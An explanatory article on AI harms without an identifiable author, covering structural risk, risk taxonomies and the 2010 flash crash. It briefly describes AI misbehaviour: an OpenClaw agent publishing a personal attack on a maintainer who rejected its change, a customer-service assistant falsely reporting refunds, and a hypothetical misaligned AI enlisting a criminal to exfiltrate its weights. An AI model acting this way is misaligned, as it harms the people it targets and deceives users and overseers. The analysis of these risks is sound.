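# AI failures with no identifiable author or intending party

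## What it means for an AI failure to have no author

Most accounts of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) blame a culprit, whether a criminal who used a system to defraud people, a company that sold a defective product, or a system that acted against its makers' wishes. Some harms are hard to attribute this way because many people, companies and AI systems contribute to them, and each contribution looks unremarkable on its own. An investigator who examines the contributions one at a time finds nothing to punish or repair. Researchers usually discuss such harms as structural risk or systemic risk.

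In a hypothetical case, an accident closes a motorway at rush hour. Four companies run navigation apps in the area, and all four apps pick the same country lane as the fastest way round. The lane can carry 500 cars an hour, but each app sends 200 drivers down it, so 800 cars arrive within the hour. The lane jams, and an ambulance stuck in the traffic reaches a patient too late. Every app did what its engineers built it to do, and no driver broke a rule. Any one company's 200 cars would have passed without trouble on their own, and if any one company had sent none, the other 600 would still have jammed the lane.

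### What "nobody did it" can mean

"Nobody did it" is a natural verdict on the jam, but it can mean that nobody caused the harm alone, that nobody intended it, or that nobody can be held accountable for it. All three look plausible in the navigation case, so they are easy to confuse. For instance, someone might hear a company truthfully say it meant no harm and conclude that it isn't accountable to anyone.

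People can intend a harm that none of them causes alone. Suppose forty people agree to ring a clinic's switchboard at the same moment so that patients cannot get through. One caller would be a nuisance at most, but all forty intended the result, and a court that has their messages can hold each of them to account. By contrast, a plumber who leaves a joint loose and floods the flat below causes the damage alone without intending it, and the neighbours know who should pay for it.

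Accountability requires more than a cause. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adopts the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. An arsonist whom the police never identify, for example, caused the fire and intended it but answers to no forum.

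Nguyen and colleagues describe a real case of this sort involving OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human supervision). An OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a prominent Python library. After the proposal was rejected, the agent published a personal attack on one of the library's maintainers. It used a human-seeming identity on the code-hosting site GitHub, on a blog and on X, and for over a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. The cause was clear, since a single agent had written the post, and the operator could have prevented it. But neither the operator nor outside observers could determine why the agent had written the attack, so the question of intention stayed open. The maintainer had nobody who could answer for the attack. The agent could not, because nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it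 or make it feel remorse.

Nguyen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this and other material, that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable for as long as they last, however hard anyone tries. They looked for 20 such conditions in OpenClaw and detected 17. The evidence for this conclusion is thin. It rests on three public documents, and an operator who stays out of reach for about a week is weaker proof of impossibility than one who is never found. Still, the incident shows that the claims about cause and accountability can be separated in a real case, not only in invented ones about plumbers and arsonists.

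The author of a harm is the person, organisation or AI system that an investigator could name as primarily accountable for it. Calling an AI system an author attributes the harm to that system's conduct, but does not imply that the system could bear a penalty.

### Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides AI risks into four groups by source, which helps distinguish harms that have no author from those that do.

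In misuse, a user deliberately has an AI system cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a fraudster gets a chatbot to write letters that pose as a bank's. In misalignment, an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, as when a customer-service assistant tells people their refund has gone through, despite having information that it has not, because training rewarded short conversations. In a mistake, an AI system causes harm without knowing that its output would do so. Shah and colleagues mention the system that took a joke for serious advice and suggested glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Structural risk comes from incentives, institutions and interactions among many parties, as in the jammed lane, rather than from one party's act or defect.

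Each of the definitions except that of structural risk gives an investigator a place to look. An investigator would look at the user in a case of misuse, and at the AI system in a case of misalignment or a mistake, then at the developer who can retrain the system or restrict its use. Many parties contribute to a structural harm, but the definition doesn't single out any of them.

A real event may not fit into just one of these divisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, warns that a risk may cut across its categories, and a small change to the navigation case shows how. Suppose there was no accident on the motorway, and a prankster had fed the apps false reports of one to have the road to himself. That is misuse, and the prankster certainly did something wrong. But he did not aim to cause a jam in the lane, let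 alone to delay an ambulance, and the jam formed exactly as it would have after a real crash. A harm has an intending party only if somebody aimed at it or knowingly accepted it, so a bad intention somewhere in the chain of causes is not enough by itself.

### How a harm comes to lack an author

An AI failure can have no identifiable author when responsibility is spread over many parties, which is known as diffusion of responsibility. This can happen even with a single AI system. A navigation app may use one company's maps, another's traffic predictions and a third's location data, and inside each company several teams and layers of management share the decisions. Nguyen and colleagues found diffusion both within and between organisations, in the literature and in interviews with 27 AI professionals. In OpenClaw's case, responsibility is spread over the developers of the framework, the companies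 that supply the underlying models, the writers of plug-ins, the platforms and the individual operators, under a licence that disclaims liability. One engineer, thinking of an aircraft maker blaming a supplier, said an AI developer could use the excuse "I am just using someone else's component." Agents can also start further agents to do parts of the work, so the list of contributors may grow while the task is still running.

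A failure can also have no author when it arises from the interaction of two or more systems whose behaviour depends on each other. If the four navigation apps respond to congestion, they will all send their drivers to a second lane when the first slows down, then switch back when the second jams. No engineer wrote a program that shuttles traffic between two lanes. The oscillation occurs only when the apps run together, so testing any one of them on an otherwise quiet road would not reveal it.

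Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures of interaction by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to cooperate (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents may cooperate where everyone else needs them to compete, as in a market (collusion). They add that errors which are tolerable in one system can compound across a network of them, and complain that developers nevertheless test their systems in isolation. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists similar risks, including strong coupling, herding behaviour, tacit collusion and a lack of safety at the level of the whole system. The navigation apps are a good example of the last risk, because all four could pass sensible safety tests without anyone testing their combined effect on traffic.

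Harm can also arise when many automated decisions go wrong in the same way, even if they don't interact. For example, three letting agents in a town might score applicants with the same commercial model, which wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in ten, perhaps because it misreads the records of people who have lived abroad. If the agents made their errors independently, all three would reject one suitable applicant in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Because the shared model errs on the same people each time, all three reject one in ten. Each agent's error rate is the same in both cases, and none would notice anything odd in its own files. Only the applicant, or someone who combined the three agents' records, would see the exclusion.

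This differs from interaction because each letting agent would have reached the same decision if the other two had never existed, whereas the navigation apps' oscillation would stop if three of the four disappeared. The literature does not always separate the two. Hammond and colleagues, for example, put correlated failures among similar systems under the heading of network effects. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, though, because better communication between systems might damp an oscillation but would not help an applicant whom every system misjudges in the same way.

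### Three questions for finding an author

A harm may seem to have no author only because nobody has looked hard enough. Three questions help organize the search. Can anyone name one party as primarily accountable? Did any human or AI system intend the harm? Would changing one party have prevented it?

The question of whether a harm has a primarily accountable party comes from *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which also classifies large-scale AI harms by intent. A party can be a group that acts as a unit, such as a company or an army. A harm with two hundred contributors may well have an author if they all work under one management.

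The single-change test, which asks about changing one party, derives from an argument by Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They observe that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. The jammed lane was designed as one of these situations, since 600 cars remain if any one company withdraws and the lane has room for only 500. If the lane could carry 700, all 800 cars would still jam it, but the withdrawal of any one company would have saved the patient. Each company's 200 cars would still be harmless on their own. All four companies would then meet the single-change test equally, so it would be no easier to decide who is primarily accountable. A harm can therefore have no single author even when a single party could have prevented it.

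The test also depends on who counts as a party. The local highway authority could have closed the lane with one barrier. If that makes it an author, very few harms lack one, because some public body could nearly always have forbidden something. An authority that neglected a duty to manage diversions is a plausible author of the jam, much more so than a parliament that might have passed a law about navigation apps. People can reasonably disagree about parties between these two, and much of the argument over particular cases is about them.

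The answers to these questions are mixed for the OpenClaw incident. For a week nobody could identify the person behind the agent, and the motive remained unclear. But a single change by one operator would have stopped the attack, so the case looks much less structural than the jam.

### Residual categories

Structural risk is defined partly by the condition that the harm does not come from one party's act or defect. It may therefore be a residual category, a class whose members have in common only that they fit no other class. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, finds such classes in almost every classification scheme. Examples include the "none of the above" box on a survey and the household junk drawer. The official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand has 77 groups for jobs "not elsewhere classified", and a job goes there when too few people do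 it. These jobs are not necessarily unimportant, since Star remarks that the rule makes "Prime Minister" a residual category.

Her main example, the early history of AIDS, is more serious. In San Francisco in the late 1970s, Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer known to doctors as a rare disease of elderly men, began to appear in younger, otherwise healthy men. An early name for the condition, gay-related immune deficiency, tied it to one group of patients. Recipients of blood transfusions and health workers also fell ill, and for several years their cases belonged to no category. In Star's account, people use a residual category as a convenient place to put whatever does not bear on their own main problem, so its contents go unexamined. The AIDS cases did have something in common, and a blood marker identified in 1985 let doctors recognise it directly. It is an open question whether a traffic jam,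 a price agreement that no one made and a run of identical refusals share anything comparable.

A risk that belongs to nobody may have nobody to study or prevent it. The police deal with fraudsters, and a developer has the means and motive to repair its own system. Shah and colleagues define structural risks but leave them outside the scope of their work, because each may need its own remedy and the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can hardly supply. That division of labour is reasonable, provided that somebody else works on structural risks.

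*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database that held 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks by its 2026 version. The researchers coded the risks by cause, assigning 42 per cent to AI systems, 38 per cent to human decisions and 21 per cent to "Other". "Other" includes both risks that arise from humans and AI systems together and risks whose source the original framework left ambiguous or did not specify. Like Star's junk drawer, it therefore groups carefully described interactions with careless descriptions.

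Slattery and colleagues also found that only 7 per cent of the frameworks covered risks from interaction among several AI systems. This figure counts classifications rather than research, so it doesn't measure how much work anyone does on the problem. Coverage is not this low for structural risk as a whole. Competition between developers and failures of governance belong to a broader group of social and economic harms, and over three quarters of the frameworks discuss something from that group, so the neglect seems to be mainly of interaction. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that multi-agent risks were "systematically underappreciated and understudied" because few multi-agent systems were yet in use and researchers had not solved the problems of a single agent.

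## How risk taxonomies define harm without an author

In early 2019, people who worked on AI policy usually sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant somebody used AI unethically, for instance to fake a video of a politician or build a drone that finds its own target and explodes. An accident meant an AI system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who worked with an AI governance research centre at Oxford, argued that this division missed a great deal.

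Labeling an AI harm as misuse or malfunction directs attention to the last step before it, either a person's action or a system's failure. Policymakers then choose remedies that act on that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on dangerous tools and punishment for offenders. The chain of causes is often much longer, and policymakers who look only at the last step will overlook chances to intervene earlier.

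Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first example is the European railways in 1914. Armies planned to travel to war by rail, on timetables so tightly interlocked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among governments that mostly thought they were defending themselves into a world war. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains worked as designed. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example is more useful for explaining this kind of cause than for showing that such causes are common.

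Their main example for AI is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back. AI might process surveillance data well enough to reveal where missiles and submarines are hidden. A government that feared losing its weapons would then be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would have made nuclear war more likely without controlling any weapons. They presented this possibility as an open question, which it was in 2019.

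A technology's surroundings also influence it. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. The engineers were under pressure that better sensors would not have relieved. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

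By the single-change test, the Uber crash was not a structural harm, because one engineer could have prevented it by leaving the brake on. This doesn't contradict Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who offered structure as a perspective to add to the other two, not as a third category. One can look for the pressures behind any harm, even one with an obvious author. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche rather than what set the avalanche off. Other writers later made structural risk a separate class, which, unlike a perspective, needs a boundary.

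### Five questions and six types

Critch and Russell wanted a classification that left no gaps, so they borrowed fault tree analysis from safety engineering. Engineers using this method start from the event they want to avoid and split it by testing one condition after another, such as whether a particular valve works. If the answers at every split cover all the possibilities, the tree covers every way the event can happen. Critch and Russell start from harm that AI has caused to a whole society and divide it with five yes-or-no questions.

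"TASRA: A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" first classifies harms by whether a unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If no such group exists, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. The paper compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which many people ruin a shared resource because each of them gains by using it.

If a particular group created the technology, the classification depends on whether its members expected it to have a major impact on society. If they expected the impact to stay small, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected". In one of the taxonomy's stories, a social media company generates a large stock of artificial hate speech to train its filters. The stock leaks onto the internet, and people who want to stir up hatred reuse it.

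If the creators expected a major impact but did not expect it to carry a substantial risk, the harm is Type 3, "worse than expected". The story for this type describes an email assistant that suggests replies and explains why it suggests them. Users accept more suggestions when the explanations make them nervous about giving offence, so the assistant's training favours such explanations. After some years, a large part of the population has become anxious and secretive in writing, which the company never wanted.

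If the creators foresaw the danger but did not mean to harm anyone, the harm is Type 4, wilful indifference. The example is a company that keeps a profitable system running after its own employees have raised concerns about what it does to users. If the creators did mean to cause harm, it is Type 5 when criminals weaponise the system and Type 6 when states do.

The tree separates accountability from intention. Only Type 1 harms have no author. In Types 2 and 3, the harm has an author but no intending party. Type 4 is less clear-cut. The indifferent company did not aim at the harm, so the case falls short of Types 5 and 6, but it knowingly accepted the harm, which makes it an intending party in the broader sense.

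The taxonomy considers accountability first, so Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, can include harms that everyone involved intended. Suppose three hundred fraudsters who have never met each improve a free program for emptying bank accounts, and the program goes on to do enormous damage. They all wanted to steal, but the damage counts as Type 1 because they are not a unified group.

Critch and Russell sort harms into Types 2 to 6 by the intentions of the creators, which makes sense only if the creators have intentions in common. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy assumed they did in an earlier classification, which therefore had no place for harms that arise when several systems built for different purposes interact. Critch and Russell include Type 1 to cover such harms, and call it "a hedge" against the possibility that the other five types are not exhaustive. Type 1 looks like a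 residual category, since a harm belongs to it when the creators lack the shared intentions that the other types require.

They also warn that a classification can cover every case without being useful. For example, every harm could be sorted by whether it happened on a prime-numbered day of the month, but this would tell us nothing helpful. They justify their own questions by arguing that accountability is relevant to where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

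The policy Critch and Russell have in mind for Type 1 resembles food regulation. People cannot detect a small amount of lead in one meal, but lead accumulates over many meals and damages the mind, so public agencies set limits and test food. Critch and Russell think some institution will eventually have to monitor how computing systems interact worldwide, because there may be harmful patterns among companies that no single company is responsible for preventing or even able to notice. They leave open whether a government agency, an international body or a professional organisation should do this.

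The boundary of Type 1 is less sharp than the diagram suggests. The opening question is about who created the technology, but the description of Type 1 covers technology for whose "creation or use" nobody is uniquely accountable. These criteria can give different answers when one laboratory makes an algorithm and thousands of organisations adopt it. One story illustrating Type 1, about employers who screen applicants with the same software, begins with a team of scientists who develop that software. A strict reader would answer yes to the opening question and move on to the scientists' expectations. Critch and Russell evidently think that a harm can lack an author because the technology's users are scattered, even if its inventors are not.

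### Two definitions from Google DeepMind

Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind and, with many others, co-wrote the approach to AI safety led by Shah. Shah and colleagues divided risks into four areas, grouping those with similar remedies. A developer can deal with a hostile user by restricting access and monitoring accounts. If the AI system is the adversary, the developer has to train it better and monitor it much as a company would monitor an employee it doesn't trust. Mistakes have no adversary and come from the complexity of the world.

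The four areas can overlap, and some risks may fall outside all of them, so they are not meant as a categorisation. For example, a misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would combine misalignment with misuse. Under this approach, a harm can be called structural even if somebody also misused a system.

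Shah and colleagues define structural risk in more than one way. Their extended abstract uses the single-change test as a definition. A harm that arises from the interaction of several parties is structural if changing only one person's conduct, or only one AI system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it.

In the longer discussion of each area, they replace the test with two conditions: no human or AI system intends the harm, and its cause lasts long enough that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract it. The first condition separates structural risk from misuse and misalignment, and the second separates it from mistakes, in which an AI system does damage through a short series of outputs while the society around it stays much the same.

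A harm can meet the slow-cause definition but not the single-change one. Shah and colleagues give the example of a world in which everyone relies on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions, so that humanity's values stop developing. This could happen over decades without anyone intending it. But if there is only one assistant, a change to that system might prevent the harm. The same problem arises with the three letting agents who share a scoring model. If the model misjudges people who have lived abroad, its developer could end all the wrongful refusals by correcting it. Shah and colleagues even treat a lending model that rejects too many applicants from minority groups as a case of misalignment, because they say a system "knows" about any reason for its behaviour that lies in the model or its training.

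Some of their other examples raise a similar problem, such as AI companions and entertainment that distract people from more genuine pursuits. Someone who slowly loses touch with her friends because she spends every evening with a chatbot could have prevented this by switching it off. One could reply that the harm is the loss of companionship across a whole population, which no single user's abstinence would affect. That is reasonable, but it means the same facts can pass or fail the single-change test depending on whether one describes the harm as hers or everybody's.

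Other harms fit the single-change definition but not the slow-cause definition. For example, fifty unconnected groups might flood an election with fabricated news, each hoping to destroy trust in the result. The single-change definition includes this case because if any one group gave up, the other forty-nine would do just as much damage, but the slow-cause definition excludes it because every group intended the harm.

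Speed is harder to judge. The four navigation apps jammed the country lane within an hour of the motorway accident, which left little time to counteract anything, but the companies might have had years to notice that their apps all favour the same short cuts. In the avalanche comparison, too, the snow builds up all winter and slides in seconds. The jam is structural if "cause" means the build-up, but not if it means the accident and what followed. Shah and colleagues do not settle which they mean. The question matters for the 2010 stock market crash, which took minutes and which Critch and Russell give as a real instance of Type 1.

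A diagram that accompanies both definitions describes structural risks as harms from interaction "where no single agent is at fault", which is a different test from either definition. If an angler and a thousand others each take more than their quota from a lake, the angler is at fault even though the fish would have disappeared without his help. The loss of the fish is structural under the single-change definition, but it may not be under the diagram's wording.

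The definitions agree most closely on harms that develop while every system does what its owner wants. Suppose twenty companies use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. Each agent faithfully serves its own company, but over several years their combined bargaining ruins the suppliers that all the companies depend on. None of the agents is misaligned, since none goes against its developer's intent. Shah and colleagues say in a footnote that most failures of this sort, where many systems serving many people together produce a bad result, would count as structural risks.

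These inconsistencies do little damage to their argument, because their work doesn't cover structural risks and nothing later in it depends on the definition. They leave structural risks out because they see them as a much bigger category and expect no single technical solution. They also leave out mistakes, but because they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle them and think a mistake alone is unlikely to cause severe harm.

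They add that people may have to decide politically what counts as a solution. An engineer can test whether an AI system overloads a power line, since everyone agrees the line should not burn out, but no test can establish how much of a country's government its citizens should hand over to AI systems. Developers can help only indirectly. For instance, if researchers learn to train models towards any chosen target, regulators will be able to demand behaviour they can describe only loosely.

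Shah and colleagues leave structural risks to others, and they partly acknowledge the drawback of doing so. They hope agreed standards will prevent competitive pressure from causing a "race to the bottom on safety". Such a race is a good example of a structural risk, since a company that refuses to cut corners may lose customers to competitors that do. Shah and colleagues' safeguards against misuse and misalignment will therefore be more secure if somebody else solves this problem.

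### Systemic risk

Some writers prefer the term "systemic risk", which often means something different from harm without an author. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use it for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. General-purpose AI means systems, such as chatbots, that can do many kinds of task. They discuss two systemic risks, disruption of the labour market and loss of human autonomy.

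The labour market shows why such a risk may lack an author. Training beginners costs money, so an employer who gives their tasks to an AI system instead is making an ordinary business decision. If most employers do the same, young people may find no entry-level jobs in their field, although nobody chose that result. The evidence Bengio and colleagues collected up to December 2025 was mixed. Studies from the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, but several others found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A British study found that highly exposed firms had slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts.

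However, their definition does not require responsibility to be diffuse. If one company supplied an AI assistant to the whole population, and people who relied on it gradually became worse at thinking critically, the harm would be systemic because so many people used the assistant. But the company would be an obvious candidate for the harm's author. The jammed lane has no author, but it is not systemic in this sense because navigation apps are not general-purpose AI and the jam affected one road.

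Bengio and colleagues also suggest that defence-in-depth, a standard way of managing risk, may be less effective against systemic risks. It combines several independent safeguards so that if one fails another may still prevent the harm, much as vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce infection. They note that these layers mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use. This is probably because a safeguard can stop something only if it is identifiable as a failure. A filter can block a request for a weapon design, but it has nothing to block when an accountant uses an AI system to prepare the accounts that a trainee used to prepare.

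Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "systemic risks" in a sense much closer to structural risk. It divides risks by who or what is mainly responsible, and reserves the term for threats that emerge from AI's place in larger social systems, that no single actor intended, and for which many actors share responsibility. It treats competitive races, accidents and corporate indifference as amplifiers that can make any kind of risk worse. This conflicts with Critch and Russell, who treat indifference as a separate type of risk. It is closer to the view of Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who found that competitive pressure contributed to an ordinary-looking car crash.

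The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from Bengio and colleagues, as they note in a footnote. Article 3 defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the European market, through the models' reach or their effects on matters such as public health, security and fundamental rights, and be able to spread at scale.

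The EU AI Act's legal definition of systemic risk concerns the power of a model and the size of the harm, regardless of how many parties contribute. The Act's *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, gives major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors as examples, and lists misuse among the conditions that affect the risk. If a terrorist used one of the most advanced models to shut down a country's hospitals, lawyers could call this a systemic risk, even though the attack would have a clear author who intended the harm and Shah and colleagues would call it misuse.

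According to Recital 115 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risks should assess and mitigate them. A regulator asking who should have prevented a systemic harm, in the European sense, can therefore start with the company that put the model on the market. There is no comparable starting point for the four navigation apps. "Structural risk" is the safer term for harm without an author, even though its definitions conflict, because "systemic risk" can refer to harm with an identifiable author.

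### The single-change test with five firms

The result of the single-change test can depend on how many other parties joined in. Suppose five firms run data centres beside one river. On hot days, an AI system at each site chooses between river water and a storage tank for cooling. Each site that uses the river takes 20 million litres a day, and the fish die if the river loses more than 50 million. Two sites take 40 million litres and do no damage, while three take 60 million and kill the fish.

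| Firms that use the river | Water taken (million litres) | Do the fish die? | If one of these firms had used its tank | Structural by the single-change test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | No | No harm to prevent | Does not apply |
| 3 | 60 | Yes | 40 taken, fish live | No |
| 4 | 80 | Yes | 60 taken, fish die | Yes |
| 5 | 100 | Yes | 80 taken, fish die | Yes |

If exactly three firms use the river, any one of them could have saved the fish by switching to its tank. If a fourth firm joins in, none of them could have done so alone. In both cases, the original three firms' AI systems made the same decisions on the same information and took the same amount of water. The harm becomes structural because the fourth firm took water at another site, perhaps a few minutes later.

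Oddly, this means that an extra contributor can leave no one who could have prevented the harm alone. If a fourth firm turns out to have been using the river along with the other three, each of the four can truthfully say in its defence that its own restraint would have achieved nothing.

The test gives more consistent results when applied before the event, to the risk instead of the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider whether a change in one agent's behaviour would alter the level of risk, whereas Shah and colleagues ask whether it would have prevented a harm. Suppose one firm is choosing between the river and its tank without knowing what the other four will do, and each of the others has an independent 50 per cent chance of using the river. If the firm uses the river, the fish die when at least two of the others do the same, and the probability of that is 11/16, or about 69 per cent. If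 it uses its tank, the fish die only when at least three of the others use the river, and the probability falls by more than half, to 5/16, or about 31 per cent.

Now suppose that tank water has become so expensive that each of the other four firms has a 90 per cent chance of using the river. The risk to the fish is 99.6 per cent if the firm joins them and 94.8 per cent if it doesn't. Its restraint makes hardly any difference because the price of tank water is driving the others to the river. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had this situation in mind, where a shared incentive pushes everyone the same way and changing the incentive makes more sense than pleading with one firm.

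The two versions of the test can give different results for the same day. If each of the five firms has a 90 per cent chance of using the river, there is a 7 per cent chance that exactly three will. Any one of those three could then have saved the fish, so the harm is not structural by Shah and colleagues' definition, even though the risk that morning was as structural as on any other.

The answer also depends on what counts as one system. If all five firms bought their cooling controls from the same supplier, a single limit in the supplier's software could have protected the river however many sites were drawing from it. An investigator could treat the five installations as five systems or as copies of one, and the definition does not specify which is correct. She would also need to know how many firms were using the river and how much water it could lose, and no single firm's records would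 show either.

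## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial exchanges keep the kind of records that an investigator of the dead fish would need. They log every trade with its time and the accounts on both sides, so researchers can reconstruct a harm with thousands of contributors almost second by second. Critch and Russell's real-world example of Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. They write that trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion within minutes. Prices recovered almost as quickly. People have since proposed two authors for the crash, a fund manager in Kansas and a man who traded from his bedroom in London.

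### Half an hour of trading

The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written jointly by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt that day, and by 2:30 pm in New York the Dow Jones index of leading shares had fallen about 2.5 per cent. Buyers had also become scarce in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The total value of offers to buy waiting on the exchange, which shows how much traders can sell at once, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

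At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The company owned shares, and selling E-minis would offset some of its losses if the market fell. It set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year the company had made a sale at least as large, using both human traders and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell on that occasion, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

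The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually hold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000, competing with the fund's program for buyers, and the E-mini fell about 3 per cent. Meanwhile, arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

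Few outside buyers remained, so the high-frequency traders began rapidly trading contracts with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in the E-mini, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The two staffs call this a "hot-potato" effect. Outstanding offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

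At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the only exchange that trades the E-mini, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Some buyers came back during the pause. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

The disruption was worse in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a large price move, and at about 2:45 they did. Staff then had to decide whether it was safe to resume trading. Some wondered whether their data was wrong, and some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. For some shares, this left only "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that firms post to meet a formal duty to quote. Shares in well-known companies traded for a penny or for $100,000.

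Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. In the previous 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds had gone through at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges cancelled all of these after the market closed. Critch and Russell say that humans were able to reverse the damage. This is mostly right, but the exchanges did not cancel trades made closer to the 2:40 price, such as a broker's automatic sale of a customer's shares at 40 per cent below it.

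### Selling in proportion to volume

Trading volume counts a contract every time it changes hands. If four firms buy and resell the same contract, they add four to the volume, even though none of them keeps it. Heavy trading therefore doesn't always mean that there are many willing buyers. When there are, a seller who follows the program's rule and keeps to 9 per cent of the volume should hardly disturb the market, but when there are few, the same rule can allow too much selling.

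The program's selling creates a feedback loop. It sells to fast traders, who soon hold as much as they want and resell, often to one another. Each resale adds to the trading volume. A minute later, the program sells 9 per cent of that larger volume, which gives the fast traders more contracts to resell and raises the volume again.

Suppose that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does. The table shows how many contracts the program sells if its buyers keep them, and how many it sells if fast traders resell each one 15 times within the minute.

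| Minute | Contracts sold if buyers keep them | Contracts sold if each is resold 15 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 2,196 |
| 3 | 988 | 4,062 |
| 4 | 989 | 6,750 |
| 5 | 989 | 10,619 |

If traders resell each contract *r* times, each contract the program sells adds 1 + *r* contracts to the volume, and therefore 0.09 × (1 + *r*) contracts to the program's sales in the next minute. Once *r* exceeds about 10, each contract sold leads to the sale of more than one contract a minute later, and the program keeps accelerating until it has no contracts left. With fewer resales, its selling rate levels off, but at a higher level than with none. Five resales per contract would roughly double the rate, from 989 contracts a minute to 1,957.

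The number of resales in a real market varies from second to second, so the example shows only the direction of the effect. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle argues that the same effect occurred in the actual sale, where hot-potato trading made the program sell faster and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

The speed of the program's selling cannot fully explain the crash. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, or some 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at more than twice that rate, but the price rose during that time because the market could absorb the faster selling once buyers had returned.

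### Whether the fast traders misbehaved

High-frequency traders were natural suspects because they had sold into a falling market and then traded heavily with little net change in their positions. In *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) tested whether these traders had done anything unusual. They used a record of every regular E-mini trade during the day sessions of 3 to 6 May, which covered more than 15,000 accounts.

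High-frequency traders in this market don't have to register as such, so Kirilenko and colleagues identified them by how they traded on the three days before the crash. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day without building up a position. An account qualified if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the days, its closing position averaged no more than 5 per cent of its daily volume, and its holdings during the day typically differed from its closing position by no more than 0.5 per cent of that volume. They labelled the 16 busiest qualifying accounts "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, about 190 on an average day, "Market Makers". Each account kept its label on 6 May regardless of how it traded that day.

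Kirilenko and colleagues then compared each group's second-by-second changes in holdings with price changes in the same second and the previous 20 seconds. The relationship during the fall was almost the same as on the previous days for the High Frequency Traders, but it changed significantly for the Market Makers. Neither group took on unusually large holdings. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the mutual fund company was trying to sell 75,000.

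The fast traders therefore seem to have followed their ordinary strategy, part of which is to trade just before the price moves. From Monday to Wednesday, the 16 accounts did about 34 per cent of the buying that took up sellers' waiting offers, but 58 per cent of such buying in the last 100 contracts before a price rise. They did much the same on 6 May. A regulator who examined any one of these accounts would have found it behaving as it had on the previous three days, when there was no crash.

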